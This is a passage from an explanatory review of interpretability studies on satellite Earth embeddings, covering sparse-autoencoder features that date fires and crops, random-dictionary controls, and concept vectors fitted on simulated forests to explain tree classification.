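### Corn at one end, developed land at the other

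Young and Keshav first examine a farming area in Iowa about 11 kilometres across, using the US Department of Agriculture's crop map for comparison. Tessera's dimension 47 separates the crops well. Of the 2% of pixels with the lowest values on this dimension, 93% are corn, and of the 2% with the highest values, 68% are developed land. A strong reading can therefore indicate either corn or developed land, depending on its sign.

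One sparse feature, number 904, is active on 40% of the area. Corn covers 91% of those pixels, compared with 45% of the whole area, so the feature is active on about four fifths of the corn. Its activity also changes with the crop from year to year, so it can't just be marking certain fields. On pixels mapped as corn in 2020 and soy in 2021, the share with an active corn feature fell from 82% to 5%, while the share with an active soy feature rose from 5% to 83%.

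Part of the contrast with dimension 47 comes from the format, since a sparse feature is never negative and so has only one end. Keeping only the values beyond a cut-off gives a raw dimension the same property. Young and Keshav tried this on 100 areas of the Corn Belt, with the same end and cut-off throughout, chosen using the Iowa example. The best raw dimensions had a median F1 of 0.90 for corn and 0.87 for soy, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for the sparse features. Tuning the cut-off for each area raised the raw dimensions' scores to 0.92 and 0.90.

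So the sparse features are hardly more accurate. Their advantage is that "active" means nearly the same thing everywhere in the region. On 16 of the 100 areas, the fixed cut-off for soy gave an F1 below 0.7, while the soy feature gave at least 0.7.

### A timing test for fire

A fire has a date, so researchers can check whether a feature responds at the right time as well as in the right place. For sparse feature $j$ in year $y$, Young and Keshav define the contrast as

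$$c_j(y) = \bar f_{j,D}(y) - \bar f_{j,U}(y),$$

where $\bar f_{j,D}$ is the feature's average activation on disturbed pixels and $\bar f_{j,U}$ is its average on undisturbed pixels in the same area. For the Dixie Fire, a feature had to have a high contrast in the year after the fire and a low one in every year before it. From the third year on, the contrast also had to be less than half its earlier value. The 32 directions described in the first section are the ones that passed. Their average activation is higher on a burned pixel than on an unburned one in 91% of random pairs, and it also peaks in the first year after each of three other Californian fires that played no part in the selection.

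The fire group has 32 features only because of where the cut-off was set. A cut-off four times lower admits 74 features and one four times higher admits only four, but all these groups date other western fires about equally well (84% to 89% correctly). Individual features are also less reproducible than the group. When Young and Keshav retrained the dictionary from five random starts, the group's average direction hardly changed, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.96 between runs, while a single feature's closest counterpart in another run had a median cosine of only 0.63. Chance would give about 0.3 with this many directions in 128 dimensions, so individual features partly recur, but a name for feature 904 applies to only one training run.

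For the ablation, the researchers subtracted the group's contribution from each embedding:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j\in F} f_j\, d_j$$

where $F$ is the group and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. They did not refit the probes. The fire probe lost its 19 percentage points of accuracy, while probes for the direction a slope faces and for trees versus grass did no worse than after random removals. Removing one strong fire feature had little effect, so the information does not depend on any single direction.

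The random removals are a weaker control than they seem, because Young and Keshav drew them from all features active on more than 0.5% of pixels but chose the fire features for being strongly active on burned ground. Subtracting the fire group probably changes the burned pixels' embeddings much more than subtracting a typical random set. Some of the 19 points may therefore come from the size of the change rather than its direction. Using random sets with the same total activation on burned ground would separate these two effects.

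### Disturbances on six continents

Young and Keshav repeated the timing test on 3,940 units in 16 settings. A unit is one mapped event, or all the ground in one area that had the same kind of disturbance in the same year. Two settings concern crops and 14 concern dated changes. For each of the 14, the researchers used some of the units, usually those from the earliest year, to select a group of features (a "family"), then tested it on the rest. A unit counts as correctly dated if the family's contrast peaks within a window fixed in advance. In most settings, that window is the event year and the year after. In the others, it is only the year after.

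The families correctly dated 85% of the held-out disturbances. For comparison, the researchers scored 200 random feature sets of the same size. The table shows eight of the 14 settings.

| Setting | Held-out units | Correctly dated | Random sets, median | Random sets, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslides after rain, Italy and China | 71 | 100% | 37% | 6–82% |
| Forest loss, East Asia | 317 | 98% | 46% | 5–87% |
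| Fire, northern Canada | 309 | 94% | 20% | 4–52% |
| Forest clearing, Amazon | 546 | 92% | 32% | 9–67% |
| Fire, western United States | 207 | 89% | 14% | 2–41% |
| New lakes and reservoirs | 158 | 87% | 22% | 6–60% |
| Timber harvest, Europe | 826 | 83% | 30% | 11–53% |
| Fire, south-eastern Australia | 274 | 62% | 37% | 20–64% |

The Canadian, Amazonian and Australian results come from AlphaEarth and the others from Tessera. Every family of features passed a test at the 5% level, most by a wide margin. The Australian family only just passed, because its score was slightly below the top of the random range. Fires, landslides and tree loss each shift the embedding in much the same way every time, and a group of features chosen using one year's events detects the shift in later years.

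Some families also work on other continents. A winter wheat family selected in the southern Plains of the United States separated wheat from other cropland equally well in Europe, with an AUC of 0.80 in both places. The fire family from California transferred less well, with an AUC of 0.85 there and 0.69 in Europe.

### Severity, season and cause

The families respond to the state of the ground in the growing season. For wildfires in the western United States, the response peaks in the year of the fire in only 2% of cases, because the conifer forests do not regrow that season. In the Southeast, where the undergrowth returns within weeks, the response peaks in the same year for 80% of prescribed burns (fires that land managers set on purpose). The response to three European windstorms also depends on the growing season. Xavier struck in October 2017 and Friederike in January 2018, both before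 the 2018 growing season, and the response peaks in 2018 in all 29 areas tested for these storms. Vaia struck in October 2018, after that season had ended, and the response peaks in 2019 in 41 of its 60 areas.

Activation also appears to rise with severity. Young and Keshav ranked 336 fires of similar size in the Southeast by the activation of the wildfire family. Wildfires made up 88% to 94% of each of the four tenths with the strongest activation, compared with 57% of all the fires. Severity is the most likely reason, since prescribed burns are usually mild, but they may also differ from wildfires in other ways because managers choose a suitable day and forest for them.

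The features do not distinguish between causes of tree loss that leave similar ground behind. In 309 matched pairs of European forest areas, one area had lost trees to wind or bark beetles and the other to logging. Even the features that belonged to only one of the two families did not distinguish between the paired areas. Burned forest is different enough to recognise. The Californian fire family responded more strongly than 95% of random sets in 38% of European fires, 3% of harvests and none of the windthrow areas. A feature that dates the loss of trees can help an official check whether a landowner cleared a plot illegally, but it cannot rule out a storm as the cause.

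### What each product keeps

The two products record different events, although they rely on many of the same satellite images. Young and Keshav compared the raw embeddings, so differences between dictionaries could not affect the result. For small wildfires in the Southeast, they divided the distance between the embeddings of burned and unburned ground after the fire by the largest such distance before it. The median ratio was 1.56 in Tessera and 1.09 in AlphaEarth, where 1 means no change. But corn and soy were more than twice as far apart in AlphaEarth as in Tessera (3.19 against 1.43, in units of the spread within each crop).

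AlphaEarth also retains the signal of a disturbance for longer than Tessera. Two years after the peak, it kept 1.7 to 3.5 times as much of the signal, depending on the kind of fire. Young and Keshav suggest that training explains the difference. Tessera learns to give a place the same description for any sample of dates within one year, while AlphaEarth models the place as changing continuously through time, which may smooth over brief events. This is a hypothesis, because there are only two products to compare and they differ in many other ways.

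The timing screen found 15 sparse features in Tessera for the small southeastern fires and none in AlphaEarth. The screen may account for some of that difference, because it rejects features that are still active in the third year, and AlphaEarth's signal fades slowly. But the ratio of 1.09 does not depend on the screen, so these fires do seem faint in AlphaEarth. A user who wants to map them would have to check for fires specifically to discover this, since a high average score on other tasks would not reveal it.

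### Most sparse features match nothing

Benson and colleagues trained a dictionary on embeddings from 100,000 patches around the world, each 640 metres across, without choosing a concept in advance. The dictionary had 1,024 directions, with an average of 16 active per pixel. They compared every sparse feature with the same 20 groups of map classes that they had used for AlphaEarth's raw dimensions. The median raw dimension matched 12 groups, but 88% of the 672 usable features in the Matryoshka dictionary matched at most one.

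The 88% figure overstates how well the features separate concepts, because it combines the 8% of features that matched exactly one group with the 80% that matched none.

Studies of language models had given Benson and colleagues another reason for caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept a dictionary's directions close to their random starting values and trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual. Given a short description of a feature, another language model could predict when it would be active with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. The directions could still be partly learned, since each could move until its cosine with its starting value fell to 0.8, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found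 that sparse autoencoders fitted to untrained language models also score about as well as those fitted to trained ones.

Benson and colleagues used a stricter version of this control, with the same logic as the randomised-weights test for heat maps. They froze the decoder at 1,024 random directions and trained only the encoder, which learns how to choose among them. In this frozen dictionary, 89% of the usable features matched at most one group, about the same share as in the trained dictionary. The frozen dictionary also had more features that matched something, 234 compared with 136. On Tessera, the share matching at most one group was 97% for frozen dictionaries and 93% for the trained one.

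### The arithmetic of a rarely active feature

The match score explains why training made so little difference. The score, called the AUROC, comes from the comparison of random pixels inside and outside a class described earlier, with ties counting half. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of the class and never outside it. A pixel where it is active beats every outside pixel, and a pixel where it is zero ties with them all, so

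$$\text{AUROC} = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

Activity outside the class can only lower this value, so a feature must be active on at least 30% of the class to reach the required 0.65. A feature that matches by being low on a class must be active on at least 30% of everything else. With 16 of 1,024 features active on each pixel, the average feature is active on 1.6% of pixels. If forest covers a third of the sample, a forest feature must be active on at least a tenth of all pixels, about six times the average.

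Most sparse features fail this requirement regardless of their directions, which is why so few match several groups. The count also misses good features. For example, a feature active on a quarter of all wetland pixels and nowhere else has an AUROC of 0.625, so it counts as matching nothing, even though every pixel it marks is wetland. Benson and colleagues conclude that their count measures how specific a sparse code is, not what the dictionary has learned.

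Limited coverage also makes sparse features worse detectors. For 13 of the groups, Benson and colleagues compared the most specific matching sparse feature with the most specific matching raw dimension. The raw dimensions separated their groups better, with an average AUROC of 0.84 against 0.75, although the median raw dimension matched eight groups. By the formula, a sparse feature must be active on at least half of a class to reach 0.75. Sparse features are useful for finding out what an embedding contains, but a probe fitted to the whole embedding is a better choice for mapping forest.

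### What training adds

The trained dictionary's clear advantage is in reconstruction. The table compares the share of the embeddings' variance that several methods leave unexplained when each describes a pixel with about 16 numbers.

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 principal components | 30% | 48% |
| Random directions with a trained encoder | 22% | 47% |
| The 16 largest principal components of each pixel | 12% | 28% |
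| Trained dictionary (BatchTopK) | 2.7% | 8% |

Benson and colleagues emphasise that their trained dictionary leaves one-eighth as much of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained as a dictionary of random directions does. Their supplement makes a harder comparison by keeping the 16 principal components that are largest for each pixel, instead of the same 16 everywhere. This method does better than the random dictionary on both AlphaEarth and Tessera, and the trained dictionary's advantage over it on AlphaEarth is only about fourfold. Choosing components separately for each pixel accounts for much of the gain, and the learned directions account for the rest.

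A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even if its directions don't correspond to concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of them active far more often than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active. TopK, the design that Young and Keshav used, recovered 43%. Real embeddings may be easier or harder than this artificial case, but a sparse autoencoder trained for reconstruction could miss rare concepts, such as an uncommon land cover.

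### Features that mark regions

Sparse features vary over much shorter distances than raw dimensions do. The median AlphaEarth dimension has a correlation length of 1,240 kilometres, while the median sparse feature has one of 20 to 33 kilometres. Training does not explain the difference, because the frozen dictionary's median is also short, at 23 kilometres. A feature that is zero on most of the Earth has sharp edges where it becomes nonzero, even if it represents something as gradual as climate. The short correlation lengths are therefore not evidence that the dictionary has found fields and villages that are not visible in the raw dimensions.

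The most active features seem to represent such broad patterns. Six features in the Matryoshka dictionary account for 40% of the total squared activation, and several lie close to AlphaEarth's leading principal components, which vary mainly between regions. Each of these covers one end of a component, such as the northern conifer belt. The training objective leads to this because 91% of AlphaEarth's variance lies between patches rather than within them, and directions that capture this between-patch variance reduce the error most.

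Benson and colleagues examined three features that respond to woody vegetation. For one of them, 80% of the 2,000 most active patches have a tropical rainforest climate. Another is most active in dry savanna and shrubland, and the third in northern conifer forest. But when the researchers divided all forest patches among the dictionary's forest features, the division agreed with maps of biomes and natural vegetation no better than random compact divisions did. This result does not support interpreting the three features as forest types that the dictionary learned without labels. The frozen dictionary also had features that concentrated on a single climate, but they covered less of each climate's range. Its dry-savanna feature responded only in the Sahel, while the trained dictionary's also responded in southern Africa, South America and Australia.

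The team also applied sparse features to the problem from the first section, where a model is used in a new region with unfamiliar land. They measured how far each test pixel lay from the training pixels and checked whether that distance predicted the model's errors. For canopy height on AlphaEarth, distances between sparse codes predicted the errors better than distances between raw embeddings in 77 of 88 tests, but an untrained random code also did better in 75. The trained code had a clearer advantage over the random one on Tessera. For elevation, sparse codes did not help on either product.

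### Encoders that see only coordinates

Regional features are even harder to interpret in location encoders, which are networks that receive only coordinates. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* describes BatchTopK dictionaries for three of them. For SatCLIP and Climplicit, an encoder trained on climate data, the dictionaries explained at least 92% of the variance. For GeoCLIP, which learned from geotagged photographs, they explained 52% at random places on land and 65% at places people visit and photograph.

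The researchers found a Climplicit feature for rainforest in the Amazon basin and another for desert in Australia. A third responded to both farmland and desert around the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, and a fourth to wedding canopies and dancing in photographs from the Middle East. The researchers named these features from pictures they looked up afterwards. The encoder never receives an image, so a feature can only select places. It cannot distinguish "Amazon rainforest" from "the Amazon" because both are the same set of coordinates, and the weddings are what people happened to photograph in the selected region.

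To rank the features, they scored how alike the places are where each one is active. With $\tilde a_i$ as the activation at place $i$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{ii'}$ as the similarity of places $i$ and $i'$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<i'}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_{i'}\,s_{ii'}}{\sum_{i<i'}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_{i'}}.$$

One version of $s_{ii'}$ compares satellite images or photographs of the two places, and the other depends on the distance between the places. The second version gives higher scores to regional features, so a feature that detects wheat on every continent would get a low score.

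Benson and colleagues applied both scores to their own dictionaries. On AlphaEarth, the image version averaged 0.47 for trained BatchTopK dictionaries and 0.44 for frozen ones. A feature equally active everywhere would score 0.26. The gap was wider on Tessera, at 0.46 for trained dictionaries and 0.39 for frozen ones. Training makes the features more coherent by this measure, but sparsity accounts for most of the score. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* doesn't compare its trained dictionaries with frozen ones. Its most practical finding doesn't depend on this comparison, because some of the highest-scoring features led the researchers to visibly faulty satellite images around Greenland.

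### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Young and Keshav looked for the best features for a known event, while Benson and colleagues described the typical feature. Both results could be true of the same dictionary, with 32 good fire features among hundreds that match nothing. Benson and colleagues' map classes also don't include burn scars or recent clearings, so even a perfect fire feature would count as matching no group.

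The training data differ as well. Young and Keshav trained a separate dictionary for each region, and the one for western fires comes from a single area about 11 kilometres across. All its directions can represent differences within that landscape, whereas a global dictionary of the same size must use many of its directions to distinguish continents and climates. Features are not numbered consistently across regional dictionaries, so someone must select and name the fire features again for each one, unless a family of features from another region transfers well enough.

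The most important difference is that Young and Keshav drew all their random control sets from the trained dictionary. Comparing against these sets shows that their screen picks the right features from that dictionary, but not that the dictionary needed training. Neither their article nor its supplement reports a test with a frozen random dictionary, which might do quite well. Among 1,024 random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.3 with it, and the timing screen would find the ones closest to the shift that fire causes.

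If frozen families dated fires as accurately as trained ones, the embeddings, which move consistently when land burns, would explain the 85% result, and the learned dictionary would not. If trained families did much better, especially in an ablation that removed equal amounts from the burned pixels, that would be good evidence that training had found the directions that represent fire. The experiment would not take long, since Benson and colleagues' autoencoders trained in a median of 22 minutes on AlphaEarth and 58 minutes on Tessera, using one graphics processor.

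## Testing embeddings with simulated forests

In the cases so far, researchers named features by comparing them with real places, where many properties of vegetation change together. A forest short of water tends to have drier leaves, less chlorophyll and a thinner canopy. If leaf water and canopy density have a correlation of 0.9 across a set of field plots, a feature that follows density alone will predict leaf water with an R² of 0.81. Physics-Informed Concept Probing (PiCo), a method from She and colleagues, avoids this problem by fitting concept vectors to computer-generated images of forests, in which researchers can change the water in the leaves while keeping the trees otherwise the same.

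### Changing one property of a leaf

Even an experiment on living plants rarely changes only one property. *Sources of variability in canopy reflectance and the convergent properties of plants* (Ollinger, 2011) describes a study in which researchers withheld water from maize for a week. The drying leaves reflected more light at wavelengths beyond 1,400 nanometres, where liquid water absorbs it. But they also reflected more visible light, probably because they had lost pigment, and more near-infrared light, which neither water nor pigment absorbs strongly. Ollinger suggests that the structure of the leaves had changed as they dried.

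Whole forests are even harder to interpret. Earlier work had linked the nitrogen in leaves to the amount of sunlight a forest reflects. Bartlett, Ollinger and colleagues (2011) concluded that this link may come from canopy properties that vary with nitrogen, such as crown shape or leaf angle.

A radiative transfer model calculates how leaves, branches and soil absorb and scatter sunlight. The part that models a single leaf is usually PROSPECT, which treats the leaf as a stack of semi-transparent plates. It uses the amounts of chlorophyll, water and dry matter (such as cellulose, lignin and protein) to compute how much light the leaf reflects and transmits at each wavelength. When Ollinger varied only the chlorophyll in PROSPECT, the leaf's visible reflectance changed but its near-infrared reflectance did not.

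The other part of the model combines the leaves into a canopy. Suppose a leaf reflects 45% of near-infrared light and transmits another 45%. A second leaf beneath it reflects 45% of the light that reaches it, and 45% of that passes back through the top leaf. Together, the two leaves reflect 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.54 of the light, not counting light that bounces between them more than once. In red light, where a leaf might reflect 5% and transmit 5%, the second leaf adds almost nothing. Near-infrared reflectance can therefore keep rising as a canopy gets leafier, after red reflectance has stopped changing.

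Simple canopy models, such as the one in *When can we detect lianas from space?*, treat a forest as two horizontal layers that extend forever. The LESS model instead traces rays of light through a three-dimensional scene, so one tree can shade another. *Retrieving the chlorophyll content of individual apple trees* uses LESS to simulate an orchard and study how the shadows in each crown change between morning and afternoon.

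### Ten forests and 21,000 images

She and colleagues started with ten forest scenes made with video-game software, four of conifers and six of broadleaf trees. They chose 50 combinations of leaf chlorophyll, water and dry matter by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides the range of each property into 50 equal steps and uses every step once, in random order, so the three properties vary almost independently. They produced 21,000 images in the bands of Sentinel-2, with the sun at three heights.

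They also calculated four properties of each canopy from the finished scenes, rather than setting each one separately: height, density, the share of the ground that vegetation covers, and the leaf area index, which is the total leaf area above each square metre of ground. If they rendered every canopy with all 50 leaf combinations and all three sun heights, the 21,000 images contain only 140 different canopies. The simulation therefore separates the effects of leaf water and chlorophyll much better than those of canopy height and density.

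Next they ran the images through a frozen network and fitted one ridge regression per property, with weights $w_k$ for property $k$. The concept vector $v_k$ is those weights scaled to length 1. For a real image with embedding $e$, the score on that property is

$$v_k = \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert}, \qquad \Phi_k(e) = \frac{v_k\cdot e - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $v_k\cdot e$ over the real training images. Suppose the weights for leaf water are (3, 4), so the vector is (0.6, 0.8). A forest plot with the embedding (2, 1) has a projection of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. If real plots average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is +1. That places the plot one standard deviation above the average along the water direction, but doesn't give its water content in grams. She and colleagues discard the regression's own scale and constant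 because they don't expect either to carry over from simulated forests to real ones.

### Three networks with different inputs

Researchers tested three transformers that take different wavelengths of light as input. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on optical and radar images of 285,288 places. The training program hides parts of the data, and the model predicts them. The model also predicts six maps that it never receives as input, including one of canopy height, so any sensitivity to height comes partly from being trained to predict it.

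In *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024) trained Prithvi-v2, a model from IBM and NASA, to rebuild hidden patches of six-band images. They used 4.2 million short image series with 30-metre pixels. Two of the bands are in the short-wave infrared, where water and dry matter absorb light. DINOv3-Sat uses only red, green and blue, and was trained on 493 million images with 0.6-metre pixels (*DINOv3*, 2025).

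She and her colleagues gave all three models images with 10-metre pixels, about 17 times as wide as the pixels in DINOv3-Sat's training images. A poor result for DINOv3-Sat could therefore come from the missing bands or from the unfamiliar scale. To separate these two causes, they also tested OlmoEarth and Prithvi-v2 with every band except red, green and blue replaced by its average value.

### How well the vectors carry over

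The researchers checked the vectors on simulated forests that they had not used in the fitting. These scenes come from RAMI-V, an exercise that compares radiative transfer models by running them on the same vegetation. Lanconelli, Gobron and colleagues (2025), in *The fifth phase of the Radiation Transfer Model Inter-Comparison exercise (RAMI-V)*, report its results for canopies modelled on real sites.

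When OlmoEarth and Prithvi-v2 used all their bands, their scores for dry matter and leaf water had correlations of 0.67 to 0.82 with the true values. In DINOv3-Sat and the two colour-only versions, the correlations were about zero for dry matter and between −0.03 and 0.18 for leaf water. Chlorophyll remained detectable in every version, which makes sense because it absorbs red light, though the correlation was lower in DINOv3-Sat (0.59). The vectors for canopy structure had correlations of 0.52 to 0.97 across all the versions.

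The colour-only versions are the strongest part of this evidence. The network and its weights were the same, but without the infrared bands its features no longer tracked dry matter, so the network's size, its training and the scale of the images can't explain the difference.

The figures for canopy structure are less certain than they look. Each RAMI-V scene has 50 images with different leaves but only one canopy, so for canopy density the 50 images count as one observation. With eight scenes, for example, a correlation would have to exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

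The correlations for leaf properties may also be lower in real forests, where leaves vary less. Simulated dry matter runs from 0.005 to 0.040 grams per square centimetre of leaf. *High spatial and spectral resolution dataset of hyperspectral look-up tables* gives a mean of 0.0048 and a standard deviation of 0.0013, based on 143 samples from 26 central European broadleaf trees, including oak and beech. PiCo's lowest value is therefore above the average for these trees. The wide range is reasonable for a study that includes conifers, whose needles are heavier, but it makes the task easier. Suppose a vector has a correlation of 0.8 across the simulated range. If its errors stayed the same size, the correlation among leaves like the broadleaf samples would be about 0.17 for dry matter and 0.51 for water. These estimates are pessimistic because some of the errors come from variation in the other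 properties, and that variation would shrink too.

A vector can also respond to two properties at once. All three models gave the sparsest scene, an African savanna, a low score for canopy density. But DINOv3-Sat's density scores varied widely among images of the same scene that differed only in their leaves. Simulation can reveal this fault but can't fix it, because no probe can separate two properties that a network has merged into one feature. She and colleagues report how each vector correlates with its own property. Its correlations with the other six properties would show whether it has this fault.

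### A forecast for Australian ground cover

The lack of sensitivity to dry matter led the researchers to make a prediction about a different task, estimating how much of the ground is green vegetation, dry vegetation or bare. Field teams in Australia had recorded these proportions at each site. Dead grass and bare soil both lack chlorophyll and look much alike in an ordinary colour image, but only the grass contains dry matter. The researchers therefore expected that removing the infrared bands would harm estimates of dry vegetation and bare ground more than estimates of green vegetation.

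Researchers paired 1,472 field measurements from 1,390 sites with Sentinel-2 images taken within 15 days. They put all the measurements from a site in either the training set or the test set, and fitted ridge regressions to the embeddings. The table shows how much of its R² each model lost when it had only the red, green and blue bands.

| Ground cover | OlmoEarth | Prithvi-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Green vegetation | 11.2% | 6.4% |
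| Dry vegetation | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Bare ground | 20.4% | 20.1% |

DINOv3-Sat also did worse than the two complete models on dry vegetation and bare ground. The prediction was specific and could have failed, but it held on field data, which is stronger evidence than in most of the earlier cases.

The result still supports the concept vectors less than it supports the physics. A remote-sensing scientist could have made the same prediction from the list of bands, without fitting a probe, because dry matter is well known to absorb short-wave infrared light. The results for dry vegetation and bare ground also count as little more than one result, because if the three shares add up to 100%, a model that mistakes straw for soil gets both wrong by the same amount. The simulated forests also contained no dead plants, since every leaf had at least 15 micrograms of chlorophyll per square centimetre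 and no brown pigment. A better test would be to predict which of two models with the same bands but different sensitivity to dry matter maps dead grass more accurately.

Replacing bands with averages might do some damage just because the model was never trained on such images. That alone wouldn't explain why the loss was smallest for green vegetation, but it could inflate all the losses. The newer release described in *OlmoEarth v1.2* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would suit this test better. Its training program set optical bands to zero at random, up to 20% of them on average, so the model was trained on images with missing bands, though not on images missing nearly all the infrared. Researchers would have to fit the concept vectors again, since each release has its own embedding space.

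She and colleagues say their findings challenge the claim in *DINOv3* that its training method works "out-of-the-box" in other domains. *DINOv3* makes that claim after tests of canopy height on sharp images, where it is well supported. Its colour-only models also matched or beat Prithvi-v2 on average in a standard set of satellite tasks. In Tseng and colleagues' comparison of frozen models, the version of DINOv3-Sat that PiCo used beat the corresponding Prithvi-v2 at recognising types of land cover in single scenes (89.2% against 82.2%). It did much worse than Prithvi-v2 at outlining French crop fields from a series of images, scoring 22.5 against 37.2 on a measure of overlap. Colour and shape are therefore enough for many tasks, but not for the one in the Australian test.

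### Dividing the credit among seven properties

The researchers then asked which properties matter when a model identifies trees. They used 28,782 Sentinel-2 patches from Germany, each 60 metres across and at least 90% covered by one kind of tree or by cleared land. A nearest-neighbour classifier sorted the patches into broadleaf, conifer and cleared, giving each patch the most common label among the training patches with the closest embeddings. Separate classifiers then distinguished four groups of broadleaf trees and five of conifers. The researchers repeated these classifications using the seven concept scores instead of the full embedding.

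TCAV cannot explain such a classifier, because it needs a gradient and counting neighbours doesn't provide one. They used Shapley values instead, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP is a widely used framework that applies the rule to predictions. For property $k$, out of a set $F$ of $K$ properties, the value is

$$\psi_k = \sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\Big[\hat p(S\cup\{k\}) - \hat p(S)\Big].$$

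Here $\hat p(S)$ is the probability the classifier gives to a class when it has the patch's real scores only for the properties in $S$. The program fills in the others with scores from random training patches and averages the results. The fraction in front gives each subset size the same total weight.

Suppose there are only two properties, leaf water and vegetation cover, and the class is oak. The average probability of oak is 0.3 with neither score, 0.5 with water alone, 0.4 with cover alone and 0.9 with both. Adding water raises the probability by 0.2 if cover is missing and by 0.5 if cover is present, so water's Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Adding cover raises it by 0.1 if water is missing and by 0.4 if water is present, so cover's Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.6, the total rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

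Seven properties have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, few enough to compute them all. She and her colleagues averaged the magnitudes of the values over the test patches, then scaled the averages to add up to 1 for each class. If all seven properties mattered equally, each would get one seventh, or about 0.14.

### Two accounts of oak and beech

Both models correctly gave cleared land low scores for vegetation cover and leaf area. But the most important property for recognising it was leaf area in OlmoEarth (0.35) and chlorophyll in Prithvi-v2 (0.28), where the importance of leaf area was only 0.14. The models also separated oak from beech by different properties. OlmoEarth scored oak well above beech for leaf water (+0.28 against −0.48), which was its most important property for recognising both trees. Prithvi-v2 gave them similar scores for leaf water (+0.03 and −0.05) but scored oak well above beech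 for chlorophyll (+0.36 against −0.37), its most important property for both.

She and her colleagues conclude that the models rely on different concepts. They may be right, but both models saw the same patches, and nobody measured the water or chlorophyll in the leaves. A single difference between oak and beech, such as leaf thickness, might fall mostly along the water vector in OlmoEarth and the chlorophyll vector in Prithvi-v2.

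The "leaf area" vector is almost certainly misnamed. Spruce stands usually have more leaf area than pine stands, yet spruce had the lowest leaf-area score of all the conifers in both models (−0.94 in OlmoEarth and −0.29 in Prithvi-v2). She and colleagues traced this to near-infrared light. In the simulated forests, more leaves meant more near-infrared reflectance. Real spruce crowns are so dense that they shade themselves, and the spruce patches reflected only 17.9% of near-infrared light, compared with 23.3% to 24.7% for the other conifers. The vector probably follows near-infrared brightness, which is a good guide to leaf area in the ten simulated forests but not in German spruce.

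Leaf area was also among OlmoEarth's most important properties for spruce and pine, so the error affects the main explanation for these trees. The researchers noticed it because foresters have measured leaf area in both. Most pairs of tree and property have no such measurements to check against, and the tests on RAMI-V scenes can't replace them because those forests are simulated too. The most useful next step would be to measure leaf water, dry matter and leaf area in a few hundred real plots and compare the measurements with the scores.

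### Explaining a substitute

The Shapley values describe the classifier that uses seven scores, but a user would normally run the one that uses all 768 or 1,024 features. The researchers justify the substitution by the seven-score classifier's accuracy, which was 92.8% to 93.8% of the full embedding's accuracy for the three types of cover and 70.0% to 83.0% for the finer groups.

These percentages are ratios of accuracies and are not corrected for guessing. Of the 1,313 conifer patches in the test set, 564 are pine, so a classifier that always answered "pine" would be right 43% of the time. If the full embedding were right 80% of the time, that classifier would keep 54% of that accuracy without using the images. Seven random directions might also keep much of the accuracy, because embeddings vary in far fewer independent ways than they have dimensions. She and colleagues' article does not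 report a comparison with random directions, so it is unknown how much the physical meaning of the seven directions contributes.

Two classifiers can also be similarly accurate for different reasons. If the full classifier is right on 80% of patches and the substitute on 64%, they disagree on at least 16% and could disagree on as many as 56%. She and her colleagues suggest keeping the full embedding for predictions and using the seven scores for explanations, which they acknowledge are only approximate.

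Researchers could test the full classifier directly with an ablation. They would subtract the water direction $v$ from every embedding, replacing $e$ with $e - (v\cdot e)\,v$, and check whether the classifier confuses oak with beech more often than after subtracting a random direction that carries as much variation. If OlmoEarth lost accuracy and Prithvi-v2 did not, the claim that only OlmoEarth relies on the water direction would be much stronger.

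### Beyond single images of forests

All seven properties describe trees and their leaves, so they can't show whether an embedding records roads, soil moisture or the age of a building. Testing a model of household wealth would need a simulator that could vary streets and roofs. Each new landscape also needs realistic scenes, and the spruce result shows what happens when the scenes leave out something that matters.

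The method also requires running the model on new images, so only Google could use it to test whether AlphaEarth's A05 responds to leaf water in simulated corn. Outsiders could test Tessera, but they would also have to simulate a whole growing season and the radar echoes. She and her colleagues used only single images because simulating changes over time would have been too complex.
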